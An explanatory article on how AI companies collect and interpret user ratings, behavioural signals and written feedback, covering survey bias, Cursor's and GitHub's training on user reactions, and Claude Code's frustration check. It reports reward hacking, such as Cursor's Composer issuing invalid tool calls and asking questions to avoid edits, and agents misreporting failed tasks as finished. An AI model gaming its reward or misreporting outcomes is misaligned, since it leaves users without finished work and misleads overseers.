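The mention of bugs also suggests that Anthropic may train on a coding session that an employee reports with `/feedback`, although the Claude Code documentation refers only to improving products and services. An employer can prevent this by setting `DISABLE_FEEDBACK_COMMAND` to 1.

OpenAI says that business customers share no data for training unless they opt in. Its rule about training on conversations with thumbs ratings appears under services for individuals. *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs* explains how opting in works for developers who use OpenAI's models through the API, the interface for building them into other software. Feedback sharing is off until an owner of the organisation turns it on. Members then see a thumbs-down button in the Playground, OpenAI's page for trying out models, and can use it to share the conversation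 up to that point, including uploaded files.

OpenAI's approach is safer for employers, because an employee can't release a confidential document by pressing a button that nobody thought to disable. It probably brings in much less feedback, since most owners have little reason to turn sharing on. OpenAI does reward eligible organisations for sharing ordinary API traffic, with up to 1 million free tokens (words or pieces of words) a day on its larger models and up to 10 million on its smaller ones. ChatGPT users get no reward for the similar kind of data they share when they press a thumbs button.

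#### Cloud platforms and a company's own collector

When a company runs Claude Code through a cloud platform such as Amazon Bedrock, `/feedback` is off by default, but the session survey isn't. Anthropic also doesn't list using a cloud platform among the conditions that hide the transcript request. The defaults may therefore not be enough for an employer that chose Bedrock to limit what Anthropic receives.

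The employer can disable product feedback through its organisation policy, which hides the transcript request. It can also set `CLAUDE_CODE_DISABLE_NONESSENTIAL_TRAFFIC`, which turns off both the survey and the transcript request. If it then turns the survey back on for its own collector, a server that gathers monitoring data in the OpenTelemetry format, the transcript request stays off.

This arrangement keeps the code from Anthropic but gives the ratings to the employer. Programmers might answer less frankly if they think a manager will take a "bad" rating to mean they can't use the tool. Employers that want honest ratings should tell staff who can see the ratings and whether names are attached.

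#### Zero data retention

Under a zero data retention agreement, the AI company doesn't store a customer's prompts or the model's responses after handling them. Anthropic offers this for Claude Code on its Enterprise plan, but has to enable it separately for each organisation, including any new ones the customer creates. Users in organisations with zero data retention never see the transcript request. OpenAI bars API customers with zero data retention from opting in to data sharing.

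In June 2026 Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention of prompts and responses for its most capable models, even for customers with zero data retention, under its *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*. It argued that some misuse is visible only across many requests, such as when an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt until one works. Staff can read a conversation only if it is flagged for potential serious harm or the customer asks in writing.

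The exception is for safety monitoring, so it doesn't give Anthropic permission to use the data as product feedback. It could still affect the transcript request, because customers must turn on retention for a workspace to use these models there, and Anthropic's documentation doesn't make clear whether the request stays hidden in that workspace. A cautious administrator would disable product feedback separately.

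Customers may soon be able to avoid the exception. In November 2026, Anthropic opened a public beta of a system that detects misuse without Anthropic or a cloud provider retaining the data (Anthropic, *Zero data retention with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards is now in beta*, 2026). Customers such as Stripe and Wells Fargo say they can use it to keep the conversation logs in an environment they control while Anthropic runs the detection.

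## What a set of ratings can and cannot measure

Session survey ratings come only from the people who answer, and they may differ from those who don't. If 80% of the answers are "good", the share of all sessions that went well could therefore be higher or lower. Statisticians call the resulting error non-response bias.

### Why an average rating is not average satisfaction

Take an invented product with 10,000 users, 70% of them satisfied. Suppose 2% of the satisfied users answer a survey, but 6% of the dissatisfied ones do, because they have something to complain about:

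- 7,000 satisfied users × 2% = 140 positive answers
- 3,000 dissatisfied users × 6% = 180 negative answers

Only 140 of the 320 answers, or about 44%, are positive, so the product seems to disappoint most of its users. If the dissatisfied users grow tired of the survey and their response rate drops to 3%, the negative answers fall to 90 and the positive share rises to about 61%, although no one is more satisfied. A team that had released a new model that week would probably attribute the rise to the model.

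If *q* is the share of users who are satisfied, and *s* and *d* are the response rates of satisfied and dissatisfied users, then

positive answers / negative answers = (q / (1 − q)) × (s / d)

In the first case, the ratio of positive to negative answers is 7/3 × 1/3, or 7 positive answers for every 9 negative ones. A thousand times as many users would give the same ratio, so a larger sample doesn't remove the bias.

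The company can't calculate the share of satisfied users from the answers either. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) describes the problem as two equations with three unknowns. The company knows how many people answered and how many answers were positive, but not the share of users who are satisfied (*q*) or the response rates of satisfied (*s*) and dissatisfied (*d*) users. The 140 positive and 180 negative answers would also fit a product that satisfies half its users, if 2.8% of the satisfied and 3.6% of the dissatisfied answered. They would fit one that satisfies 90%, if those rates were 1.6% and 18%.

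One of the two response rates can easily be several times the other when the overall rate is tiny, such as the 0.1% of responses that get a reaction at Meta AI. The two couldn't differ much if nearly everyone answered.

### How many answers a small change needs

Even without any bias, it takes a lot of answers to detect a small improvement. Suppose a company runs an A/B test to find out whether a new version raises the share of "good" answers from 80% to 81%. By the usual standards, it accepts a 5% chance of seeing a difference where none exists (5% significance) and wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real (80% power). The number of answers it needs in each group is about

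n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

With p₁ = 0.80 and p₂ = 0.81, the formula gives about 25,000 answers per group. If the product asks for a rating in 1% of sessions and 10% of those users respond, one session in 1,000 produces an answer, so each group needs about 25 million sessions. If it asked in 0.5% of sessions, the default rate for Claude Code on the cloud platforms, each group would need about 50 million.

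Larger changes are much easier to measure. Detecting a rise from 80% to 85% takes only about 900 answers per group, or 900,000 sessions at the 1% rate. A session survey can therefore reveal a badly broken release fairly quickly, but few products have enough users to confirm a one-point improvement.

An A/B test offers some protection against non-response bias because, as Müller and Sedley point out, the bias matters less when it affects both groups equally. If *s*/*d* in the formula for positive and negative answers is the same in both groups, the version with a larger share of satisfied users still scores higher, although the size of the difference may be wrong.

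But a new version can also change who answers. Suppose 80% of users are satisfied with either version, and 10% of both satisfied and unhappy users answer the prompt in the old one. If the new version makes unhappy users slightly less inclined to complain, and only 9.4% of them answer, the share of positive answers rises from 80% to 81%. With 25 million sessions in each group, the company would have a good chance of finding a statistically significant improvement even though satisfaction hadn't changed.

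### What goes into one answer

A session score combines several things. A programmer who answers "bad" may mean that the code was wrong or the responses were slow. They may also have hit a usage limit halfway through, faced a problem no assistant could have solved, or started the day in a bad mood.

Many of the problems users report have nothing to do with the model. When engineers commented on coding agents for *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), 24% described problems with setup, credentials, outages or quota limits. Another 21% described the effort of prompting and steering the agent, and 18% the effort of checking its output. Better answers would reduce the effort of steering and checking, but they wouldn't prevent outages.

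Speed also affects ratings. Müller and Sedley report that when Google tried out a redesign of one product, users' satisfaction correlated strongly with how fast they thought the product was, and the team reduced delays before the full launch. An AI company's ratings could fall if overloaded computers slowed its responses, even if the model stayed the same.

The mix of tasks also affects the average. *Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution* (2026) covers 5,000 rated conversations with an assistant that guides people through recipes and DIY jobs. Users rated recipes higher than DIY, so the average would rise if a larger share of conversations were about recipes, even if the assistant stayed the same.

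In the same study, three annotators read the transcripts and rated them from the user's point of view. Their ratings correlated with each other at 0.70 but with the users' ratings at only 0.24. The annotators could see the whole conversation, but not how the user's task turned out or how much patience the user had left. A company that reads transcripts to find out why ratings fell will often lack the same information.

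### Peaks, endings and the latest event

People also give some parts of an experience more weight than others. The best-known evidence is a 1996 study by Donald Redelmeier and Daniel Kahneman of 154 patients having a colonoscopy and 133 having kidney stones broken up with shock waves. The patients reported their pain throughout the procedure and later judged how much they had suffered in total. Their judgements correlated strongly with their pain at the worst moment and during the last three minutes, while the length of the procedure made little difference. Psychologists call this pattern the peak–end rule.

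*Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule* describes an earlier experiment in which people held a hand in painfully cold water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In another trial, they did the same, then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to 15°C, which most still found painful. About two thirds chose to repeat the longer trial, even though it included all the pain of the shorter one and more.

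The effect can be modest. In 2003, Redelmeier, Joel Katz and Kahneman reported a randomised trial with 682 colonoscopy patients, in which doctors gave half of them a few extra minutes of milder discomfort at the end. Those patients rated the whole procedure 4.4 out of 10 for unpleasantness, compared with 4.9 for the others.

Later studies complicate the rule. In *Mental effort and discomfort*, which used a mentally demanding task and is therefore closer to programming, the average level of effort helped predict what people remembered, along with the peak and the end. In *Effect of the trajectory of exertional breathlessness on symptom recall and anticipation*, 47 people did an exercise test that ended with two easier minutes. Peak breathlessness explained 43% of the variation in how breathless they remembered being, and breathlessness at the end explained no additional variation. The worst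 moment may therefore be a more reliable predictor of what people remember than the last moment.

When a session survey appears in the middle of a task, the latest event probably affects the rating the way an ending would. If Claude works well for an hour and then deletes the wrong file, a programmer surveyed at that moment will probably think mostly of the file. Half an hour later, with the file restored, the same programmer might answer "fine". This is an extrapolation from the patients, who gave their overall judgements after the experience was over. A programmer can also judge the code itself, which should reduce the influence of a single bad moment.

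Asking for ratings at random moments would help, because the effects of recent good and bad events would partly cancel out over many answers. The average would still give too much weight to recent moments and bad ones, and too little to long stretches of uneventful, competent work.

### What the user doesn't know yet

Suppose Claude repairs a payment form, the tests pass, and the programmer rates the session "good". A week later, the form turns out to reject every customer with an apostrophe in their name. The programmer answered honestly, but the rating is now wrong and nobody will correct it.

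In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people notice bad advice. Participants answered reasoning questions, then discussed five of them with an advisor, usually a language model. The researchers had instructed the advisor to argue for a particular answer. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed helpful models 67% of the time and consistently wrong ones 21% of the time. Without that feedback, they followed helpful models 38% of the time and consistently wrong ones 48% of the time.

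These figures measure whether people took the advice rather than how they rated it. But people who can't tell good advice from bad can't rate it accurately either. Programmers can judge answers more easily than most users because they can run the code. Someone who asks for career advice may wait years to see the result, and even then won't know how much of it was due to the assistant.

*GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026), a paper from Amazon, compares satisfaction with success more directly. AI agents handled retail and airline requests from simulated customers, and mostly automatic checks determined whether each request had succeeded. Three people then rated 150 of the conversations. Of the conversations they rated satisfactory, 57.5% had failed, compared with 57.3% of the whole sample, so a satisfactory rating did not help predict whether a request had succeeded. One conversation broke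 off in the middle of the task and scored zero for success, but the raters gave it 4.6 out of 7.

The raters were reading about someone else's problem. A real customer would eventually notice that no refund had arrived, but not in time for a survey straight after the conversation. More evidence helped. When Bodhwani and colleagues gave an LLM judge (a language model that grades other models' output) the customer's goal and a record of the agent's actions, 20% of the conversations it accepted had failed, compared with 40.2% of all the conversations it graded.

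An agent's own report can also mislead users. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer for simulated users. Some failed tasks looked finished because the agent misreported the outcome, and misreporting was associated with higher satisfaction. Real users might be more suspicious, but they often delegate tasks to avoid checking every step.

Users can also rate a more reliable assistant lower. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, had 200 people discuss policy questions with one of four versions of the same model. The version instructed to put accuracy before agreement got an average satisfaction rating of 3.76 out of 5, while the default version got 4.41. In a separate test, where a user kept pushing for wrong answers, the accuracy-first version ended up right 81.9% of the time and the default version 59.6%.

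The ratings and the accuracy scores came from different tasks, so participants didn't knowingly prefer wrong answers. They may have found the accurate version cold. In a second study, other participants got feedback on emails they had written, and the quality of the final emails didn't differ detectably between versions.

### Developers' sense of speed

Developers often misjudge how much time AI saves them, even after finishing the work. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) had 16 developers complete 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and randomly allowed or prohibited AI for each task. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

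The slowdown finding is out of date. In a February update, METR (2026), the research organisation that ran the trial, estimated that AI reduced task time by 18% for developers who had taken part before and by 4% for new recruits, though both uncertainty ranges include zero. The true savings are probably larger, because many developers now refuse to work without AI or hold back the tasks where it would help most. But METR still describes developers' own estimates as potentially "quite unreliable", and newer models don't give people a better way to judge how long a task would have taken without AI.

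People can underestimate or overestimate how quickly they work with AI. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) cites an earlier trial of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, in which developers finished a small, self-contained task 56% faster but estimated a gain of about 35%. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), people predicted that simple tasks would take 43 seconds with AI, but the tasks took 86 seconds. A company therefore can't correct developers' estimates by subtracting a fixed amount.

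Satisfaction isn't a good measure of how much time users say they save. *Beyond the Commit* (2026) surveyed 2,898 engineers about Copilot. Although 86% were satisfied or very satisfied, about 60% reported saving less than an hour a week. The correlation between satisfaction and reported time saved was only 0.34. Nearly 400 engineers were very satisfied but reported saving just 30 minutes a week, while more than 100 who reported saving over two hours were neutral or dissatisfied.

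A tool can make work more pleasant without making it faster, so the satisfied engineers weren't necessarily wrong. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, 51% of the technical users of AI agents said the agents lowered their mental load and 31% said the agents raised it. Their answers had almost no relation to the hours saved. A high satisfaction score is good evidence that people like using a product, but an employer that wants to know whether the product saves time has to measure the time saved.

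### Remedies and their limits

Inviting users at random helps make the sample representative, but users can still decline. When METR surveyed technical workers in early 2026, only about 2% of those it emailed responded. Frequent users also have more chances to see an invitation, so they may be overrepresented even if the company picks users at random. According to INSEAD Knowledge's *Online Feedback Requests Are Effective, Even if Ignored*, a request for feedback can influence people's behavior even if they don't answer it, so the users a company asks may stop being typical of those it doesn't ask.

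Weighting corrects for differences the company can observe between users who answer and users who don't. If heavy users give 60% of the answers but make up 20% of the user base, each of their answers can count for less. Weighting fails when satisfaction determines who answers, because the company doesn't know how satisfied the users who don't answer are.

Morandi and Viswanathan tested several corrections on data where they knew the true share of good responses. They took 10,232 AI responses, 62% of them good according to GPT-4's scores, and simulated users who were more likely to rate the bad ones. Based on the raw ratings, the estimated share of good responses was 26%. Weighting by topic raised the estimate only to 36%, because unhappy users still answered more often within each topic.

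The researchers' best method added assumptions about how often satisfied users answer and how much more often dissatisfied users do. It estimated 55%, with a range from 38% to 72%. That is much closer to the true figure, but the test favoured the method, which assumed that satisfied users typically answer about 7% of the time, the same as the average in the simulation. When the researchers removed the simulated tendency to complain, the method was off by 12.5 points and the raw ratings by only 2.5. A company that used the method with poor assumptions could therefore make its figures less accurate.

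The company could test its assumptions by having experts check a small random sample of sessions in full. This is expensive, and the experts would need each session's outcome as well as its transcript.

Keeping a question's wording fixed prevents a company from mistaking the effect of new wording for a change in its users. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers in three different ways how much more valuable AI had made their work. The median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, although METR had designed two of the questions to give roughly the same result. A question about speed gave a median of 3 times. If a company switched from one wording to another between releases, the difference in answers could easily look like progress. However, fixed wording won't correct a question that fails to distinguish the model from the test server.

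The most direct way to catch hidden failures is to follow up once the outcome is known, for example by asking a week later whether the fix still works. Like an emailed survey, this relies on people's memory and willingness to reply. A company can instead check what happened to the code, but only if it can connect the rating to the code. An answer to the Claude Code survey isn't enough on its own to make that connection.

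Even when researchers measure the code itself, the result can depend on the method. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) examined how long code written with AI agents lasts before someone changes it. Code that agents wrote under human supervision lasted longer than human code by some definitions, but the difference was not significant when lines were counted another way. For the agent Devin, the data covered so few shared projects that the analysis could only have detected a difference if its code disappeared at least about three times as fast as human code, or at most about a third as fast. Survival is also an ambiguous measure of quality, because programmers may delete good code when plans change and keep bad code because they are afraid to change it.

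## Signals from what users do

Users who never answer a survey still accept edits, ask for another answer and close the window. A company can log these actions in almost every session without interrupting anyone, but it has to guess what each action means.

### The main signals

| Action | Usual inference | A case where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing the conversation | The answers are worth building on | The user is still trying to get the first request done |
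| Leaving | The user has what they came for | The user has given up |
| Copying an answer | The answer is good enough to use | The user wants to show a colleague the mistake |
| Regenerating an answer | The first answer was poor | The user wants several options |
| Editing and resending a message | The model misunderstood | The user changed their mind |
| Undoing a change | The change was wrong | The user is comparing the program with and without it |
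| Interrupting an agent | It was on the wrong track | The user remembered a useful detail |
| Accepting code | The code is right | The user wants a template and will rewrite most of it |
| Ignoring suggested code | The suggestion was wrong | The user was already typing the same line |
| Switching models | The first model wasn't good enough | The user hit a usage limit |
| Returning the next day | The product is useful | Yesterday's bug is still there |

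How much a company can learn from an action depends on how much more common it is after success than after failure. Suppose that, at some point in a chat, 70% of users have what they need. If 80% of them leave at that point, but so do 60% of the others, leaving is weak evidence of success. The calculation is

odds of success after the action = odds before × (share of successful users who do it / share of unsuccessful users who do it)

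If 70% of users succeed, and 80% of those users leave after an answer compared with 60% of the others, then knowing that a user left raises the probability of success from 70% to only 76%. If 40% of successful users copy the answer but only 5% of the others do, knowing that a user copied it raises the probability from 70% to 95%. These figures are invented, but they show why a company would look at what users did just before they left. Someone who copied a formula and closed the window probably succeeded, while someone who rephrased the same question three times probably didn't.

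Session length is ambiguous in the same way. A programmer may spend three hours with Claude because each finished feature gives them an idea for another, or because the first one still doesn't work. If a better model fixes a bug in one turn instead of six, sessions get shorter, and a team that treats long sessions as a success would mistake the improvement for a decline. Session length is even less useful with agents, since the user may be away while the agent works.

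Returning to a tool is stronger evidence of satisfaction, because people who have a choice seldom go back to one that wasted their time. In August 2026, OpenAI began ranking ChatGPT plugins higher if people keep using them after installation, according to its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). This should lower the ranking of plugins that people try once and abandon, but it could also hurt a good tax plugin that people need only once a year.

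A company needs to know how satisfied users were in some sessions before it can tell what an action means in its own product. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025), from Carnegie Mellon University and All Hands AI, proposes a method called PULSE for comparing agent designs. PULSE collects ratings from users, trains a model to predict satisfaction, and combines the real ratings with predicted ones so that it can also use sessions nobody rated. But any non-response bias in the ratings could carry over to the predictions for users who didn't give one.

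### Cursor Tab: training on accepted suggestions

Coding tools have better behavioural signals than most chatbots because they can record whether the user accepts a piece of code and whether that code is still there later. Cursor, an AI code editor, uses these signals to train its models.

Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. It handles over 400 million requests a day. In September 2025 Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explained how Cursor trains it on what users accept and reject. They illustrate the method with a simple reward:

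- 0.75 if the user accepts the suggestion
- −0.25 if the user rejects it
- 0 if the model shows nothing

If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance gets an average reward of 0.15, and one with a 10% chance gets −0.15. The model therefore maximizes its reward by showing only suggestions with more than a 25% chance of acceptance. Cursor could set any other threshold *t* by rewarding acceptance with 1 − *t* and rejection with −*t*. The reward it actually uses is more complicated and also depends on the suggestion's size and the chance to jump elsewhere in the code and suggest more.

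GitHub Copilot had an earlier way of deciding when to show a suggestion. In 2022, a programmer named Parth Thakkar found that Copilot used a small separate model to compute a score from 11 inputs, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. If the score was below 15%, Copilot showed nothing. Cursor wanted the Tab model itself to learn when not to suggest anything.

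Cursor trains the model with policy gradient, a form of reinforcement learning. The calculation is valid only for suggestions from the version being trained, so after each update Cursor has to release the new version to users and collect new reactions. One round took 1.5 to 2 hours.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and most of the gain came from showing fewer unwanted suggestions. If the old accept rate was 30%, for example, rejected suggestions fell by about 30%. That makes the tool less distracting, but it doesn't mean the model got better at predicting what programmers want to write.

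Developers also have to decide what counts as a rejection. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an imitation of Cursor's method in an open-source coding plugin. The plugin records a rejection if the user makes another edit or doesn't press Tab within 10 seconds. Under this rule, a programmer who takes 12 seconds to check a long suggestion, or who types the suggested line by hand, would count as having rejected it.

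### GitHub: from accepted code to kept code

GitHub originally optimised Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions* (October 2025), the company realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions.

A suggestion with a high acceptance rate may save little typing. If Copilot users accept a closing bracket nine times out of ten and a 200-character function three times out of ten, the bracket has three times the acceptance rate but saves an average of 0.9 characters per suggestion, compared with 60 for the function. GitHub therefore added a count of the accepted characters that users keep. Its new model raised that count by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%, while cutting delays by 35%.

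Counting characters has the opposite weakness, because it favours long-winded code. GitHub had a similar problem during training, when an early version wrote longer completions with too many comments, so the company penalised unnecessary comments. GitHub describes the training reward as based on the code's quality, relevance and helpfulness, and doesn't mention acceptance, so leaving user reactions out of the reward evidently doesn't prevent reward hacking.

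GitHub uses users' actions mainly to decide what to ship. For next edit suggestions, a Copilot feature that proposes changes to existing code, a large reasoning model grades the output during training. GitHub then A/B tests the most promising versions. It published the results for three releases in 2025, each compared with the version then in use. The last column multiplies the changes in the shown and acceptance rates, assuming both are relative.

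| Release | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Hide rate | Total accepted (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | +17.9% | +10.0% | −17.5% | about +30% |
| May | −18.8% | +23.2% | −20.0% | no change |
| November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −25.6% | about −4% |

The April release had the smallest rise in acceptance rate, but it was the only one that increased the number of suggestions developers accepted. In May, GitHub responded to complaints about too many suggestions by removing many unwanted ones, without reducing the number accepted. The November release probably removed a few useful suggestions as well. That may be a good tradeoff, since developers also hid suggestions less often, but it can't be detected from the acceptance rate alone.

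Some developers thought the feature intervened too readily, while others wanted it to intervene constantly. An average hides this disagreement, and GitHub says it is exploring a version that adapts to each developer's habits.

Acceptance also depends on who is using the tool. In a study of tens of thousands of its users, Cursor found that junior developers were more likely to accept code from Tab, while senior developers were more likely to accept code from agents. Each standard deviation of experience was associated with a rise of about 6% in the rate of accepting an agent's code. If a company gains a large customer with many senior engineers, its agent's acceptance rate could rise even though the agent hasn't changed, a problem that an A/B test avoids.

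### Composer: training an agent on reactions

Composer, Cursor's model for larger jobs, reads files, edits code and runs commands. Developers usually train such models in simulated programming environments. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argued in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (March 2026) that simulating a computer is much easier than simulating the person using it. They described how Cursor also trains Composer on reactions from real users.

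Cursor collects billions of tokens from people's interactions with the current version of its model and turns them into rewards. It then adjusts the model, runs a set of tests to check whether the new version has become worse, and releases it if the results are good. A full round takes about five hours.

In Cursor's A/B test of an improved Composer 1.5, the rate at which the agent's edits stayed in the codebase rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and delays fell by 10.3%. The first two changes are small, and the company's post doesn't give the starting rates or margins of error. The shorter delays could also explain some of the drop in dissatisfied messages.

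Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad scores. One involved tool calls, which it issues to read files or run commands. Cursor originally threw out examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to issue an invalid call when it was likely to fail at a task. Cursor fixed this by including invalid calls as bad examples.

The second trick was harder to spot. Part of the reward depended on Composer's edits, so Composer couldn't lose points for code it didn't write. It learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Asking is often the right thing to do, but this reward never gave Composer a reason to stop asking and start working, and the share of responses with edits fell sharply. Cursor noticed this in its monitoring and changed the reward.

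The same principle works well for Tab. A Tab model gets zero reward when it suggests nothing, which is sensible because the programmer hasn't asked for anything and can keep typing. A Composer user has asked for a change, so the reward has to penalize responses that avoid making it.

Users can correct a model only through the reactions that the company decides to count. Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in real use, because real users notice when their work isn't getting done, and that each attempt becomes a kind of bug report. They are partly right, but in the first case users' reactions to the failures never reached the reward, and in the second Cursor's monitoring caught the problem.

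The method also misses problems that appear late. Users usually react to a Composer edit within an hour of its being suggested, so a payment form that fails a week later doesn't affect the reward. Cursor expects that as agents take on longer tasks, users will react less often but will be judging finished work.

To compare versions of the software around its models, Cursor also tracks the share of an agent's code changes that remain in the codebase after fixed intervals, which it calls the Keep Rate. This can catch problems that appear after the session, but bad code still counts as a success if nobody has looked at it, and code is more likely to go unchecked as people give agents larger jobs. ZenML's summary of Cursor's account lists another measure, in which a language model judges how satisfied the user is.

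User reactions can also influence training less directly. In a conference talk on Composer, summarised on the AI Engineer site (2026), the speaker describes using feedback and product measurements to create better tests and harder training tasks. The model then trains on those tasks instead of learning from each user's reaction.

### GPT-5's router and model switching

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT used a router to choose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model for each request. OpenAI said it continuously trained the router on real signals, including when users switched models, how often they preferred particular responses, and measured correctness.

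Users' manual switches between models are a natural signal for a router to learn from. If people often switched to the reasoning model when they asked about contracts, the router could start with that model for those questions. But people also switch because they want a faster answer or are curious about another model. Measured correctness is a useful check, since users may choose the quick model for questions it gets wrong.

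The router changed which models people used. According to The Decoder, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman said soon after the launch that the share of free users using reasoning models had risen from under 1% to 7%, and the share of Plus subscribers from 7% to 24%. These figures are weak evidence of satisfaction because the router chose the model for many of these users.

In December 2025 OpenAI stopped automatically switching users to reasoning if they were on its free plan or Go, its cheapest paid plan. It said feedback showed these users preferred the standard chat experience. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* attributes the change to cost in its title. Both reasons could be true, since reasoning takes longer, which many people dislike, and costs more to run.

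OpenAI's 2025 description no longer fits most of ChatGPT. In June 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT* still called ChatGPT a "single auto-switching system". In August, *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) announced that one model would give Plus and Pro subscribers both instant and more carefully reasoned answers, with a slider to set how much it reasons. On 14 September, OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from switching automatically to reasoning on both plans, except for safety.

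In ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu, the Instant setting no longer moves up to a higher thinking level on its own, except in workspaces set up for specialised medical use, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu models and limits*. In ChatGPT Business, it can still add reasoning automatically, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*. The help page doesn't explain whether OpenAI trains that feature on user behaviour. A user who moves the slider up after a weak answer leaves much the same signal as one who switched models in 2025, but it is unclear whether OpenAI trains on it.

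### The frustration check in Claude Code

On 31 March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published about 512,000 lines of Claude Code's source code. Developers who read it found that Claude Code checks users' messages for signs of frustration. Anthropic told Axios that the leak was "a release packaging issue caused by human error" and that it exposed no sensitive customer data (*Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code*, 2026).

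Claude Code checks for profanity, insults and phrases such as "so frustrating" and "this sucks", according to Scientific American's *WTF, Anthropic’s Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear*. The check uses a regular expression, a fixed text pattern, rather than a language model. Alex Kim, an independent developer who analysed the leaked code, called this ironic for an AI company but also practical, because pattern matching costs almost nothing.

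If a message matches, Claude Code appears to record it as negative. Tangermann's *Claude Leak Shows That Anthropic Is Tracking Users’ Vulgar Language* quotes the developer Rahat Chowdhury, who found that the program sends this flag to Anthropic's analytics without changing its behaviour towards the user. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team replied that the team tracks the flag on a dashboard as one signal of whether people are having a good experience. Kim described it as a way to see whether frustration rises or falls between releases.

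Chowdhury also found a fuller classification of users' moods that applies only to Anthropic's employees. When an employee seems frustrated, Claude Code asks them to share the transcript.

A fixed pattern will make many mistakes. It could flag a programmer who is swearing about a colleague's code, and it would miss one who politely writes "that is still not the file I asked about". A sudden change in how often it matches after a release is still worth investigating, as with a biased satisfaction score.

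Anthropic could also use the flag for other purposes. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Scientific American that companies can move a signal collected for one purpose into other parts of a product, in ways users don't expect or agree to. Neither Cherny's reply nor Kim's analysis mentions training. If Anthropic trained Claude to avoid triggering the flag, Claude might learn to soothe programmers instead of fixing their code.

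### Actions compared with ratings

| | Ratings | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | A small share of sessions | Nearly every session |
| Effort for the user | A keypress or more, and an interruption | None beyond using the product |
| Awareness | Users know they are giving an opinion | Users often don't know that anyone counts the action |
| Consent | Users can decline each time | Users have to find a setting or stop using the product |
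| Ease of gaming | Users can lie with one click, and models can flatter | Users have to act against their own interests, but models can avoid actions that lead to penalties |

Users' actions provide data on nearly every session, but only from people who still use the product. Suppose 800 contented programmers accept 40% of a tool's suggestions and 200 unhappy ones accept 10%. If everyone sees the same number of suggestions, the overall acceptance rate is 34%. When the unhappy programmers cancel, the rate rises to 40%, so losing a fifth of its users makes the product look better. A team should read acceptance rates alongside the number of people who leave.

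Some users' choices can change how others are asked for consent. In September 2026 OpenAI changed the default permissions for new connections to health data in ChatGPT, so that ChatGPT usually no longer asks each time before using the data. OpenAI justified this partly on the grounds that more than 70% of Health users already chose that option. New users who would prefer to be asked can change the setting, but only if they know about it.

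Interface design can also unintentionally distort what users do. If a company makes the accept button larger or hides the undo button in a menu, people will probably accept more and undo less. Comparisons over time are only fair if the controls stay the same.

When a user's actions and rating disagree, which one to rely on depends on what the company wants to know. If a programmer answers "bad" but keeps all the code, the code was probably useful and the session unpleasant, perhaps because the agent was slow or needed constant correction. A team working on code quality should give more weight to the kept code, and a team working on the experience to the rating.

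Later evidence usually deserves more trust than a rating given during the session. If a programmer rates a session "good" but removes the code the next day after finding a bug, the removal is the better guide to the session's quality. The rating is still the better guide if they removed the code because the customer cancelled the feature.

Return visits are also better evidence of satisfaction when users are free to switch products. An employee whose company pays for only one coding assistant will return to it every morning even if they dislike it, so their ratings are more informative than their usage. When someone can choose among several assistants, returning to one is stronger evidence than a "good" rating given out of politeness.

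Ratings and actions can also agree and still mislead the company about quality. A user who enjoys flattery may give a thumbs-up and come back the next day, and a programmer who can't see a security hole may praise the code and keep it. In those cases the company needs evidence that doesn't depend on the user's judgement, such as a security test or a fact check.

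## Feedback users write in the conversation

Many people who never press a thumbs button still type "that's the wrong file". A message like this is more useful to a developer than a thumbs-down because it explains what went wrong, and it is much more common. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to sort the user messages in WildChat, a public collection of over a million conversations with the models behind ChatGPT. In 26.5% of the messages, users tried again and gave feedback on the previous answer. Another 1.25% were praise. In the Google study of a coding tool, users gave a thumbs rating on only 0.6% of turns.

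### How a program finds feedback

Written feedback is mixed in with ordinary requests, so researchers usually have another language model look for it. They give that model a conversation and a description of what counts as feedback. The model copies out any passage of feedback in each user message and assigns it to a category. A program then links the passage to one of the assistant's responses. This method can catch a polite complaint that a keyword check for frustration would miss.

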